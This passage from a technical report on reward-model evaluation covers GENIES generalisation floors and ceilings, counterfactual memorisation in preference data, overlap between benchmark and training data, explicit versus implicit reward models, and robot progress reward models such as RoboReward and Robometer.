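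Another experiment used sources on which the rule was wrong more often than right. A model that learned about predictability from these sources should prefer less predictable responses, so it should do badly on targets where the rule does well. But there was no visible correlation between the models' performance on targets and the rule's. This counts against the second explanation but doesn't refute it. Many of these sources were narrow, and their preferred responses often shared obvious words, so the models may have learned to recognise those words and ignored predictability.

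The third explanation is that reward models learn features more easily when those features are common in the pretraining text. For instance, a model might learn to favour a helpful or agreeable tone, and responses with that tone also tend to be predictable. This would explain why predictability matters even when the source data does not reward it. Clymer and colleagues consider their evidence for this explanation weak because none of their experiments directly varied how common a feature was in pretraining.

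### Larger models and other training methods

The experiments covered models with about 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. On the extreme shifts, accuracy on the target improved with model size, and faster than the floor did. On the shifts that probe for a wrong rule, larger models did no better on average. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those the predictability rule would make, so there was no sign that larger models relied on it less.

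The smaller models were still useful for predicting which shifts would be hard. Accuracy on the 69 shifts correlated at 0.74 between the smallest and largest models, and at 0.95 between the two largest. The models' sizes span only a factor of ten, so the pattern may not hold for much larger models.

Clymer and colleagues selected 15 difficult shifts as a benchmark and compared seven ways of adapting the largest model. The best was Mass Mean Shift, which averages the model's internal activity separately for good and bad responses and takes the difference as a direction for "follows the instruction". It then chooses the response whose activity lies further in that direction.

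| Method | Differential elicitation on the 15 shifts | Accuracy after training on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 86% |
| LoRA | 4% | 94% |
| Predictability rule (the floor) | 0% | 55% |
| Guessing | −1% | 50% |
| Matching the ceiling on every shift | 48% | – |

LoRA did better when training and test data matched, but Mass Mean Shift did better on new data. Even so, Mass Mean Shift achieved only a quarter of the possible gain, and on 6 of the 15 shifts it did about as well as guessing or worse.

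Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA is also less general than the averages suggest. The benchmark's shifts were chosen partly because standard training generalised poorly on them, which puts LoRA at a disadvantage. On the full set of extreme shifts, the two methods tied at 0.07. On the probing shifts, Mass Mean Shift scored 0.14 and LoRA 0.09, while guessing scored 0.08 because the floor there was below 50%.

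Nearly all of the lead comes from two of the 15 shifts, the sycophancy test and the shift from short to long responses. On short to long, LoRA scored 0.00, guessing 0.52 and Mass Mean Shift 0.63. If the ceiling was at least 90%, LoRA's accuracy was about 3% or less, so it had learned to prefer short responses almost always. Mass Mean Shift avoided that rule, but its accuracy was about 60%, only slightly better than guessing at picking the right response.

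### When the ceiling is wrong

A ceiling should indicate what the base model could already do if reward training brought it out, but training on the target can teach the model something new. One target is a set of puzzles that state which materials are denser than others and ask, for example, which is the second densest. After training on the hard version, LLaMA-7B reached 99% accuracy on it, and Clymer and colleagues suspect the model had learned a small procedure specific to these puzzles.

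This makes reward training on the source look worse than it was. If the reward model scores 60% on the puzzles and the ceiling is 99%, its elicitation is 0.61. But if the base model's existing knowledge could support only 75%, the fair figure would be 0.80. To limit the problem, Clymer and colleagues used at most 650 target examples.

Some evidence suggests that many of the low scores reflect unused ability. Replacing about six of the 650 source examples with target examples completely changed the results for most of the shifts tested. Six examples are unlikely to teach a new skill, but they can show the model that its current rule is wrong. That few examples could also slip into a training set unnoticed and turn a failed test into a pass. On the shift from short to long responses, however, the model kept preferring short responses even when a tenth of its training examples contradicted this,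 perhaps because it memorised those examples.

Cues in the target data can inflate the ceiling as well. In the sycophancy datasets, certain prompts always went with certain correct answers, so a model trained on them could score well without judging the responses. Clymer and colleagues made cleaned versions of some datasets and measured the ceiling on those. For most shifts, though, they measured it on the target data itself, including any cues they had overlooked.

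The ceiling can also be too low. On the harmlessness dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, Le and colleagues used a model trained on the original labels as the ceiling, but students trained on a small teacher's labels beat it. If a model trained only on the source also beat the ceiling, its elicitation would exceed 1. To reduce this risk, Clymer and colleagues set the ceiling at the highest accuracy that any of seven methods reached on the target. LoRA was the best method for 81% of the targets.

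Even a perfect ceiling would not show that the model has a general concept of following instructions, because a base model that reaches 95% on history questions and 95% on maths problems may have learned a separate rule for each. Clymer and colleagues suggest training on one diverse set of instructions, so that a single reward model must reach the ceiling on all of them. Their targets also change the instructions and the responses at the same time, so separating the two effects would require a floor and a ceiling for each cell of the two-by-two design.

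### Finding a floor for current reward models

Nobody appears to have repeated the *GENIES* experiments on current models in 2025 or 2026. We therefore do not know whether newer reward models still fail its tests for wrong rules, or how much reward training now adds on its extreme shifts, but recent work provides better floors and some evidence about the role of pretraining.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that a language model already contains a usable reward model. Learning to predict text is mathematically equivalent to one form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. For a complete response y to an instruction c, the inferred reward is

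R(c, y) = α log P(y given c) + V(c),

where P is the probability of the response, α is a positive constant and V(c) depends only on the instruction. V(c) cancels when comparing two responses to the same instruction, so the more probable response always wins. This is almost the rule that *GENIES* used as a floor, except that it uses the sum of the logarithms instead of the average.

The proof assumes that the training text comes from an expert who pursues the true reward with some randomness. Ordinary text often doesn't meet this assumption, because people write down misconceptions and mistakes. In *GENIES*, the predictability rule scored 40.7% on questions that invite common misconceptions and 18.4% on requests for a wrong answer. Probability is a reasonable guide only when the best response resembles what people usually write.

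*RMGAP* tested this method and three other ways of getting judgements from the same general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows how often, given two responses, each method preferred the one that suited the prompt.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probability of the response | 61.30% |
| Probability of answering "yes" when asked to verify the response | 66.81% |
| Ranking all four responses together | 58.23% |
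| Grading each response separately | 43.77% |

The best trained reward model scored 69.97%, which is 8.7 points above the response-probability floor but only 3.2 points above the verification floor. A weak floor would therefore make reward training seem more valuable than it is. A fair comparison should use the strongest untrained method available as the floor. This also applies to robots, where zero-shot reward models can serve as the floor. *GENIES* did not include a verification prompt as a floor, so its differential elicitation may be somewhat too high.

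Even the 3.2 points may not come from reward training, because the trained model is based on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best base model of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%. The floor and ceiling therefore need the same base model as the reward model. *RMGAP* also has no ceiling, because it did not train a model on its own kind of prompts. Without one, a score of 69.97% could mean that reward models generalise badly to these prompts or that the prompts are hard even with suitable training.

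Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to respond to instructions before being used as a judge. Its accuracy is the right floor for deciding whether extra reward training is worthwhile, but it doesn't show what a model learns from predicting ordinary text alone. Measuring that would also require testing the version from before instruction tuning.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence that pretraining shapes what reward models prefer. They had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models based on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".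 The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, both before and after instruction tuning.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the difference between the Llama and Gemma models was largest at the start of training, narrowed over roughly the first third, and then stayed about the same. In runs with other amounts of data, it took about 100,000 preferences to offset most of this difference. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 preferences.

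This fits the explanation that pretraining makes some features easier to learn, since the reward data was the same and only the base model differed. However, it does not replicate *GENIES*, because the questions have no correct answer, so preferring "freedom" over "love" is not a failure to follow instructions. One-word answers also leave out most of what a reward model has to judge. A direct test would give two base models the same reward training and check whether each model's mistakes on new instructions match its own predictability rule more closely than the other model's.

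## Check for memorised training examples

A reward model that scores above its floor has learned something from reward training, but it may have learned verdicts on particular training examples rather than a rule that works for new ones. Researchers use "memorisation" for this problem and two others, and each of the three needs its own check.

| What happened in training | Toy example | Check |
|---|---|---|
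| The model stored individual examples | One photograph of the red cube on the shelf scores high because the model trained on that photograph | Train copies with and without the example and compare them |
| The model learned a cue peculiar to one dataset | The photographer took most pictures of successes in the morning, and morning light now raises the score | Test on data where the cue is absent or points the other way |
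| The training data contained the test items | Some "held-out" instructions and their photographs were in the training data | Search the training data for matches |

Memorised examples mainly inflate the score on familiar instructions, because the model has no memorised label for a new one. A cue specific to the dataset can also inflate the score on held-out instructions from the same dataset. If the training data contained the test items, the test doesn't measure generalisation.

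### Train copies with and without an example

The direct way to test whether a model memorised an example is to retrain it without that example. Feldman and Zhang (2020) studied image classifiers this way in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They started with the model's chance of labelling an example correctly after training on the full dataset, minus its chance after training on the same data without that example.

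Removing examples one at a time takes far too much computation. With 50,000 examples and a target standard error of 0.1, it requires on the order of 50,000 / 0.1² = 5 million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each copy of the model on a random subset of the data. Each example is either in a copy's subset or not, so every copy provides evidence about every example, and the number of runs no longer depends on the size of the dataset. They still used 2,000 copies for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the method to language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, with 400 copies for each of three text collections.

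Verhoeven and colleagues brought this measure, counterfactual memorisation, to reward models. For a pair of responses, one of which a person preferred, it is

mean P(correct) over copies trained on the pair − mean P(correct) over copies not trained on it,

where P(correct) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred response wins. If the mean is 0.95 with the pair in training and 0.60 without it, memorisation is 0.35.

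A model could rank a pair with memorisation of 0.35 correctly even without having trained on it. A probability of 0.60 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4 in favour of the preferred response, and 0.95 to a gap of about 2.9. If every copy were close to these averages, they would all rank the pair correctly, and training on it would only make them more confident.

The difference also conceals whether the model does well or badly, so both averages matter. These figures are invented:

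| With the pair | Without the pair | Memorisation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | The model learned part of the answer from other pairs and stored the rest |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | A rule learned from other pairs already gives the answer |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | The pair is an exception to a rule the model otherwise follows |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | The model learned almost nothing about this pair |

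High memorisation can help a model generalise. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, about 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang argue that many of these examples are rare but genuine cases, such as an unusual view of an object, which help the model recognise similar cases.

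### How the 2026 study measured reward models

Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the responses. PRISM has about 1,400 users and 57,900 response pairs, with ratings from 1 to 100. In the first turn of each conversation, the responses came from different models in a pool of 21. The English part of COMMUNITY has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all its responses.

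For each dataset, they trained 25 copies of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Each pair was in the training data for 20 copies and held out from the other five. They split the data by user, so each copy trained on all of a person's pairs or none of them. Otherwise, a copy could learn someone's tastes from one conversation and use them to score a held-out pair from another.

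When the data is split by user, leaving out one pair also leaves out everything else that person contributed, so a memorisation score of 0.35 may partly reflect what the model learned from the person's other pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that this matters little, because memorisation varied much more among one user's pairs than between users.

With only five copies on one side of the subtraction, the estimate for a single pair is imprecise. If the probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 from copy to copy, the standard error is

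0.2 × √(1/20 + 1/5) = 0.1,

so the 0.35 in the example could easily be 0.2 or 0.5. Patterns across thousands of pairs are more reliable.

Their training method may also have affected memorisation. They trained for three passes through the data, which probably increased it. Accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one pass, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. But they used LoRA, which trained only about 2% as many weights as the model contains, and earlier studies found that such methods reduce memorisation. The figures therefore may not match those for a reward model trained in the usual way.

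To check whether model size affected the results, Verhoeven and colleagues trained ten copies of a 3-billion-parameter model. Its memorisation estimates correlated strongly with the smaller model's and were slightly higher. This supports the main patterns at small scale, but they draw no conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters.

### What the reward models stored

To find out which pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' own information about users and chatbots. They then used a small network to predict each pair's memorisation from these features and measured how much each feature contributed. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and about a third on COMMUNITY. These associations don't prove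 that any feature caused the memorisation.

The models used much of their memory on easy pairs. For pairs in the training set, P(correct) rose with the strength of people's preference for one response, but for unseen pairs it barely changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a poor use of memory, because a reward model would ideally handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only the difficult ones. They argue that it happens because making the model more confident about an easy pair is a safe way to reduce the training loss.

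In PRISM, the strength of a user's preference may have been the best predictor of memorisation partly because the training loss included a term for it. The loss for COMMUNITY had no such term, and strength of preference was still the best predictor there. However, it was harder to measure in COMMUNITY because users only picked a favourite. The researchers had to infer it from prompts that several people saw.

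### Find cues that belong to one dataset

A dataset cue shows up as high memorisation on the pairs that contradict it. Most pairs don't show high memorisation, because a model can learn the cue from any part of the data and apply it to the rest. Suppose people usually prefer chatbot A's responses to chatbot B's, and the reward model has learned to recognise A's style. It will judge most unseen pairs of A and B responses correctly. When a person prefers B's response, relying on style gives the wrong answer, so the model gets the pair right only if it memorised the answer.

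Verhoeven and colleagues found this pattern in PRISM. When someone preferred a response from a generally less popular chatbot, the models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on unseen ones. The reward models' ranking of the 21 chatbots closely matched the users' ranking, so the cue is informative within PRISM. It would be much less useful for comparing two responses from the same chatbot, as a reward model has to do when it trains a policy.

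COMMUNITY has no such cue, since one model wrote everything, but it has another artefact of data collection. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or topics. They conclude that the models memorised this trait through the users' prompts and preferences, although the models received no information about education. These users' choices may instead be harder to predict from other people's, which would also produce high memorisation because the split removes all of a user's pairs at once.

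Likewise, the models over-relied on length and compliance, so they had to memorise cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal. The most memorised PRISM pairs included some where the preferred response was a single word. By contrast, measures of sycophancy contributed little overall.

These findings suggest which cues to remove from the training data to test whether the model relies on them. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole user groups or whole chatbots. The equivalent in a robot dataset would be holding out all the videos from one camera, laboratory or labeller. If removing a chatbot from the training data lowers accuracy much more than removing the same number of random pairs, the model was probably relying on that chatbot's style.

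### Measure memorisation of whole instructions

No published study appears to have measured counterfactual memorisation for whole instructions in a reward model, so the method below is an inference from the work on pairs. The user-level split is a precedent for removing examples in groups. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) is another, since it estimates the average effect of training on a group of examples rather than on each one.

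The simplest version replaces the pair with an instruction c:

memorisation of c = mean accuracy on c over copies trained on c − mean accuracy on c over copies not trained on c.

Copies not trained on c must have seen none of its outcomes. The accuracy should also come from fresh outcomes that no copy trained on. Otherwise the figure mixes memory for particular photographs with what the model learned about the instruction. Testing on both kinds of outcome separates the two, as in this invented example for "put the red cube on the shelf":

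| Copies | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the instruction | Used in training | 98% |
| Trained on the instruction | Fresh | 90% |
| Not trained on the instruction | Fresh | 70% |

The 8-point difference between the first two rows reflects the model's memory of the photographs, assuming the two sets are equally difficult. The 20-point difference between the last two rows reflects what the model learned from this instruction's data and could not work out from other instructions. This second difference should be close to zero if the reward model combines the meanings of "red", "cube" and "shelf". It should be large if the model stores a separate rule for each instruction, provided that the photographs of failures include near misses.

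Paraphrases can hide this kind of memorisation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, texts with many near-duplicates usually had low counterfactual memorisation, because removing one copy left the others in training. Articles about stock options that differed mainly in the company name and figures scored about 0.04, while an unusual text in capital letters scored 0.65. If "set the scarlet cube on the shelf" stays in the data when "put the red cube on the shelf" is removed, the measured memorisation may be near zero even if the model stored a rule for only that goal. The test should therefore remove all wordings of a goal together.

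The compute needed is manageable for a small model. For the toy language, one could shuffle the 100 instructions into five groups of 20 and train five copies, leaving out a different group each time. Doing this with five different shuffles produces 25 copies. Every instruction is then in the training data of 20 copies and missing from five, as in the 2026 study. Each copy trains on 80% of the data, so all 25 take about as much compute as 20 full training runs. Removing one instruction at a time would take 520 runs for the same number of measurements, with five copies trained without each instruction and 20 trained on all of them.

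The shuffles matter because instructions that are missing at the same time affect each other's results. If "red cube on the shelf" and "red cube on the tray" were always removed from the training data together, the drop in accuracy would reflect the loss of both. Verhoeven and colleagues rearranged their splits so that no two users were missing together in more than three of their five held-out runs.

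Whether 25 copies are enough depends on how much their accuracy differs. If accuracy on an instruction has a standard deviation of 0.1 between copies, the standard error of its memorisation estimate is 0.05, which is small enough to detect the 20-point difference. If each copy gets the instruction entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error can reach 0.25. Reducing it to 0.1 would then take about 160 copies.

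For large models, a method that takes much less compute is to train two models on complementary halves of the data. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, points out that this gives an unbiased estimate of memorisation. The estimate for any one example is noisy, but an average over 100 instructions may still be useful. Feldman and Zhang also tried training the network once and retraining only its last layer on each subset, but this completely failed to detect memorised examples. Retraining only the layer that outputs the reward would probably fail for the same reason, since the rest of the network has already trained on all the data.

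### Search for test items in the training data

The usual way to check for overlap is to search for long runs of text that appear in both the training data and the test. Lambert describes checks based on eight consecutive words or word parts, or on 50 consecutive characters. Long prompts rarely share that much text by chance.

A search for eight-word matches needs adjusting for short instructions. "Put the red cube on the shelf" has only seven words, so the search would miss even an exact copy. A search for six-word matches would find the copy but also flag "put the red cube on the tray", which is a different goal. It would still miss "set the scarlet cube on the shelf", which means the same thing but shares only four words in a row. For instructions built from a template, it is better to compare meanings, or at least the words that fill the template.

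*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a compromise for longer prompts. It removes any training prompt that exactly matches a test prompt, ignoring minor formatting differences. It also removes training prompts that share a run of words with a test prompt, but only if the two also share something specific, such as a quoted title or a named person. This rule flagged 27 of 12,999 training prompts.

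In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used an overlap analysis to explain why their reward model, OpenReward, had a smaller advantage on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, than on other benchmarks. OpenReward can search for evidence before choosing between two responses. The training data of two competitors, JudgeLRM and RM-R1, overlapped substantially with RewardBench, while OpenReward's overlapped very little. All three models start from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. PandaLM is a second benchmark unrelated to OpenReward's training data.

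| Reward model | Overlap with RewardBench | RewardBench | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReward | Minimal | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| JudgeLRM | Substantial | 74.5% | 72.4% |
| RM-R1 | Substantial | 68.3% | 72.7% |

The overlap explanation fits JudgeLRM, which trailed OpenReward by only 3.2 points on RewardBench but by 7.1 on PandaLM. It doesn't fit RM-R1, which trailed by more on RewardBench (9.3 points) than on PandaLM (6.7). Hu and colleagues conclude that OpenReward's results come mainly from generalisation. Their analysis makes memorised test items an unlikely explanation for OpenReward's score, but it can't show how much the overlap helped the other two models, because the models also differ in their training methods and the rest of their data.

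Retraining without the overlapping items gives a more direct answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, learned that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with RewardBench. They removed the affected pairs from the main source of overlap, which reduced matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445, and retrained two reward models. Surprisingly, RewardBench scores rose, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger one. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference.

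If the models had memorised answers to RewardBench, their scores should have fallen. One reason they didn't may be that the overlap was in the prompts, and a model can't tell which of two new responses is better just from having seen the prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. The increases are also small enough to be chance variation between training runs. A match is therefore a reason to retrain or to score the matching items separately, but it doesn't prove that a result is inflated.

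Finding no matches doesn't rule out memorisation. Lambert notes that some models have trained on test problems with only the numbers changed. Training and test labels can also share a bias even when no text matches. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 decided some of RewardBench's correct answers, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. A search of the reward data also misses the pretraining data, which is often secret. Newly written prompts, like those of Malik and colleagues, avoid most of these problems until they end up in training data.

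### Why the way of computing the reward matters

Two reward models trained on the same data from the same base model can still learn different things. In earlier tests, Razin and colleagues showed that paraphrasing the responses could make an implicit reward model fail without harming an explicit one. They attribute the difference to how each model computes its reward.

An explicit reward model takes the network's internal representation of the instruction and response together, a list of numbers h(c, y), and multiplies each number by a learned weight:

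R(c, y) = u · h(c, y).

An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the response, compared with the probability P₀ before reward training:

R(c, y) = β log [P(y given c) / P₀(y given c)],

where β is a positive constant. If training doubles a response's probability, its reward is β log 2.

To see what each one learns from a single comparison, Razin and colleagues assume that the internal representations stay fixed. For the explicit model, a training step adds a small multiple of h(preferred) − h(rejected) to the weights u. The score of any other response then changes in proportion to

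h(other) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)].

Suppose the preferred response has the representation (1, 0), the rejected one has (0, 1), and a paraphrase of the preferred response has (0.9, 0.2). The paraphrase's score rises in proportion to 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.7. The particular words don't matter as long as the network represents similar meanings with similar numbers, which it learns to do largely in pretraining.

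One-word responses show how the implicit model behaves differently. A language model computes a raw score for every possible next word, using a separate set of weights for each, and converts the scores into probabilities. If "yes" is preferred to "no", a training step raises the score of "yes" and lowers that of "no", but doesn't change the weights for "agreed" and "disagree". Those two words start with equal rewards (β log 1 = 0), and the changes to "yes" and "no" shift their probabilities by the same factor, so their rewards stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that this continues however long training lasts, so the implicit model's accuracy on unseen one-word responses stays at 50%.

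With longer responses, the result can be worse than a tie, because a training step can lower the reward of a response that means the same as the preferred one if it uses a different word where both words were likely. This is consistent with the 2% accuracy on paraphrases in their agreement experiment. They trained the whole network in all their experiments, so the effect does not depend on the simplifying assumption of fixed representations.

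A second set of experiments used reward models trained on mathematics problems.

| Test after training on mathematics | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics from another dataset, with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results in the first row are nearly identical, so a reader who saw only that row would not expect the gap in the second. The explicit model's advantage is also limited to changes in wording. Neither model could judge chat or code after training on mathematics.

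Razin and colleagues found that an implicit model could learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. This is evidence against another explanation for implicit models' weakness, that they have to learn to do both. The test used a puzzle that is easier to check than to solve. The task is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised correct routes in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it couldn't produce a single correct route.

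Released models show a similar pattern. In *RMGAP*, an implicit reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 55.4% of direct comparisons, compared with 64.7% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit model built on the same family. The two had different training data, so the architecture may not account for the whole gap.

### Low memorisation can hide a wrong rule

The agreement experiment also shows the limits of measuring memorisation. The implicit model was as accurate on new prompts as on training prompts, so its accuracy gave no sign of memorisation, but what it had learned was tied to the wording of a few responses.

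Counterfactual memorisation subtracts a model's average performance on an example when that example is left out of training from its average when the example is included, so it detects only what the model loses without the example. If the model can learn a rule from the remaining examples, the rule affects both averages equally and cancels out, whether it is right or wrong. In the toy language, a reward model that gives a high score to any object on furniture might classify ordinary successes and failures with 98% accuracy, with or without a given instruction in training. Its memorisation score would be zero, the same as for a model that has learned what every word means.

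Low memorisation of an instruction rules out a stored verdict for it, provided that the reward function is still highly accurate when trained without that instruction or any paraphrase of it. The reward function might still ignore the instruction, use only its category, or rely on a surface cue.

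## Test robot reward models on new tasks and scenes

A reward model for robots can easily learn to ignore the instruction. Most of its training videos show successes, and the usual label for a frame is the share of the video that has already played, so a model can fit the labels by estimating elapsed time. Three systems from 2026, RoboReward, Robometer and Describe-and-Assess, use different methods to try to prevent this. All three were tested on large collections of unfamiliar videos, but most of these tests change the robot, the scene and the instruction together, so they give only limited evidence about new instructions.

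### How a progress model learns

Suppose a video of an expert completing a task has T frames. The progress label for frame t is

p = t / T.

In an eight-frame video of a robot putting a red cube on a shelf, frame 2 has a progress label of 0.25 and frame 8 has a label of 1. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and train their model to give each bin a probability. The predicted progress is the average of the bins' centres, weighted by these probabilities. Operators often keep recording after the task ends, so the researchers watched ten videos from each dataset to find the usual end point and labelled every later frame 1.

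The instruction plays no part in this formula, so training also needs videos that look like progress but deserve a low score.

### Three ways to make the instruction matter

For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues take successful demonstrations, which get the top grade of 5, and turn them into failures or partial successes by rewriting the instruction. GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI, describes each video and plans instructions that the video would fulfil only partly or not at all. A small language model then writes one instruction for each grade from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini rejects sets whose grades don't fit the written criteria. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the instruction "place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit and "clean the pot on the stove" gets none.

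This includes the swap test in the training data, as LOReL's wrong-instruction examples did. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short to create incomplete attempts, and added human-graded attempts by real robot policies. They then trained the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples.

Rewriting may introduce a new cue because instructions written by the language model never have grade 5. The reward model could therefore base its grades partly on the wording instead of the video. Lee and colleagues asked for instructions in the style of the originals, and the shortened videos pair original instructions with low grades. Both should weaken the cue. One could test for it directly by removing the video from the input and checking whether the model still predicts the grades better than chance.

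Liang and colleagues' Robometer also learns from comparisons. It starts from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and trains on more than a million videos of people and 21 kinds of robot. In training, the model receives an instruction and two videos, predicts progress for one video and chooses the one that better fulfils the instruction. A failed attempt needs no progress label, because it only has to rank below a success. Some pairs show a better and a worse attempt at the same task, and others show a video and a copy that partly runs backwards. To teach the model to use the instruction, other pairs combine a video of the instructed task with a video of a different task, whose correct progress is 0 throughout.

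Half of these wrong-task pairs combine two datasets. The instruction may then name an object visible in only one of the two rooms, which makes the choice easy. Pairs from the same dataset are harder. Robometer's training data also includes the RoboReward examples, many of which are near misses.

Describe-and-Assess needs no reward training. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, designed it after noticing that general models tend to assume success. They asked GPT-5.3 to reward a robot for "unfolding the shirt" in a video where it was folding one. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the picture changed from frame to frame, which would reward any movement under any instruction. Describe-and-Assess splits the job into three steps:

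1. A general vision-language model receives the instruction and the video, and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. The model receives the video and the list but not the instruction, and describes what happens in each sampled frame.
3. The model receives the instruction and the description but not the video. It states what the finished task would look like and grades each frame's progress towards that state.

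The describer isn't given the goal, so its description is less likely to be biased towards success. Changing the instruction can affect the description only by changing the list of objects.

### Three measures and their blind spots

Chen and colleagues compared TOPReward with Robometer using **value order correlation**, a measure of frame order. Liang and colleagues calculate it as the Pearson correlation between score and time in a successful video, which ranges from −1 to 1. A model that only counts frames gets 1.0 on every video, whatever the instruction. The correlation also doesn't depend on the level of the scores, so 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 do as well as 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their survey that tests with only successful, steadily advancing videos can't distinguish progress from elapsed time.

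Value order correlation can be misleading. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the plain Qwen3-VL model on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and successes in 16 tasks. The fine-tuned model had a higher value order correlation on RoboFAC than Robometer had without fine-tuning (0.73 against 0.65), but it was much worse than Robometer at ranking good attempts above bad ones.

**Kendall's tau** measures that ranking. It takes several attempts at one task, compares the final scores in pairs, and calculates

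τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Suppose a failure scores 0.2, a partial success 0.5 and a full success 0.4. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33. Random scores give an average τ of 0. A frame counter also gets 0, because it gives every attempt the same final score, so all the pairs are tied. In the RoboFAC experiment, the fine-tuned Qwen3-VL model reached only 0.10, while Robometer reached 0.44.

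All the attempts in a comparison share one instruction, so tau doesn't measure whether changing the instruction changes the score. A model that ignores the instruction can get a tau of 1 unless the failures include near misses. Tau also puts coarse grades at a disadvantage because they produce more ties. If RoboReward gives both a partial and a full success a 4, the pair adds nothing to tau's numerator but still counts in its denominator.

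**Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the predicted and correct final grades. It can test whether a model uses the instruction if the same video appears under several instructions. Suppose each video has five instructions, with correct grades from 1 to 5. A model that ignores the instruction must give the video the same grade every time. Its best choice is 3, which gives an error of (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2. The metric treats grades that are too high and too low alike, but a high grade for a failure is often worse in policy training because it rewards the wrong behaviour.

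### New descriptions on familiar robots

RoboRewardBench, the test set that Lee and colleagues built, contains 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. The researchers tested 22 models, including these:

| Model | Error, all datasets | Error, attempts graded by people (RoboArena) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
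| Qwen3-VL 8B (base of RoboReward-8B) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B (base of RoboReward-4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

The Qwen3-VL rows give the baseline error without reward training. Reward training reduced the error by 0.227 for the larger model and 0.187 for the smaller one, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the results.

RoboReward-8B had a lower error than its base model on 19 of the 23 source datasets, the same error on one and a higher error on three. Its errors ranged from 0.100 to 1.394. The highest was on a dataset in which two arms reach for and unfold towels, where the base model's error was 1.085. On another dataset, with tasks such as setting a table and making coffee, RoboReward-8B had an error of 1.200, compared with 0.700 for its base model and 0.100 for the general model Gemini 3 Flash. Most of these datasets have 100 or fewer test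 examples, and some cover only a few tasks, so a large error may come from one or two instructions.

The labels may favour GPT-5 mini, which helped create them. A person checked every label, but could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning while doing so. Such a bias might partly explain why GPT-5 mini ranked above GPT-5 and two later versions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini also beat those models on the attempts that people graded.

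Lee and colleagues split the data by task description, so no original description appears in both training and test. All 23 test datasets also supplied training videos, so the robots and laboratories are familiar. This makes it the best of the three benchmarks for isolating the effect of new instructions, though some of the new descriptions may only paraphrase familiar ones.

### New robots, rooms and tasks together

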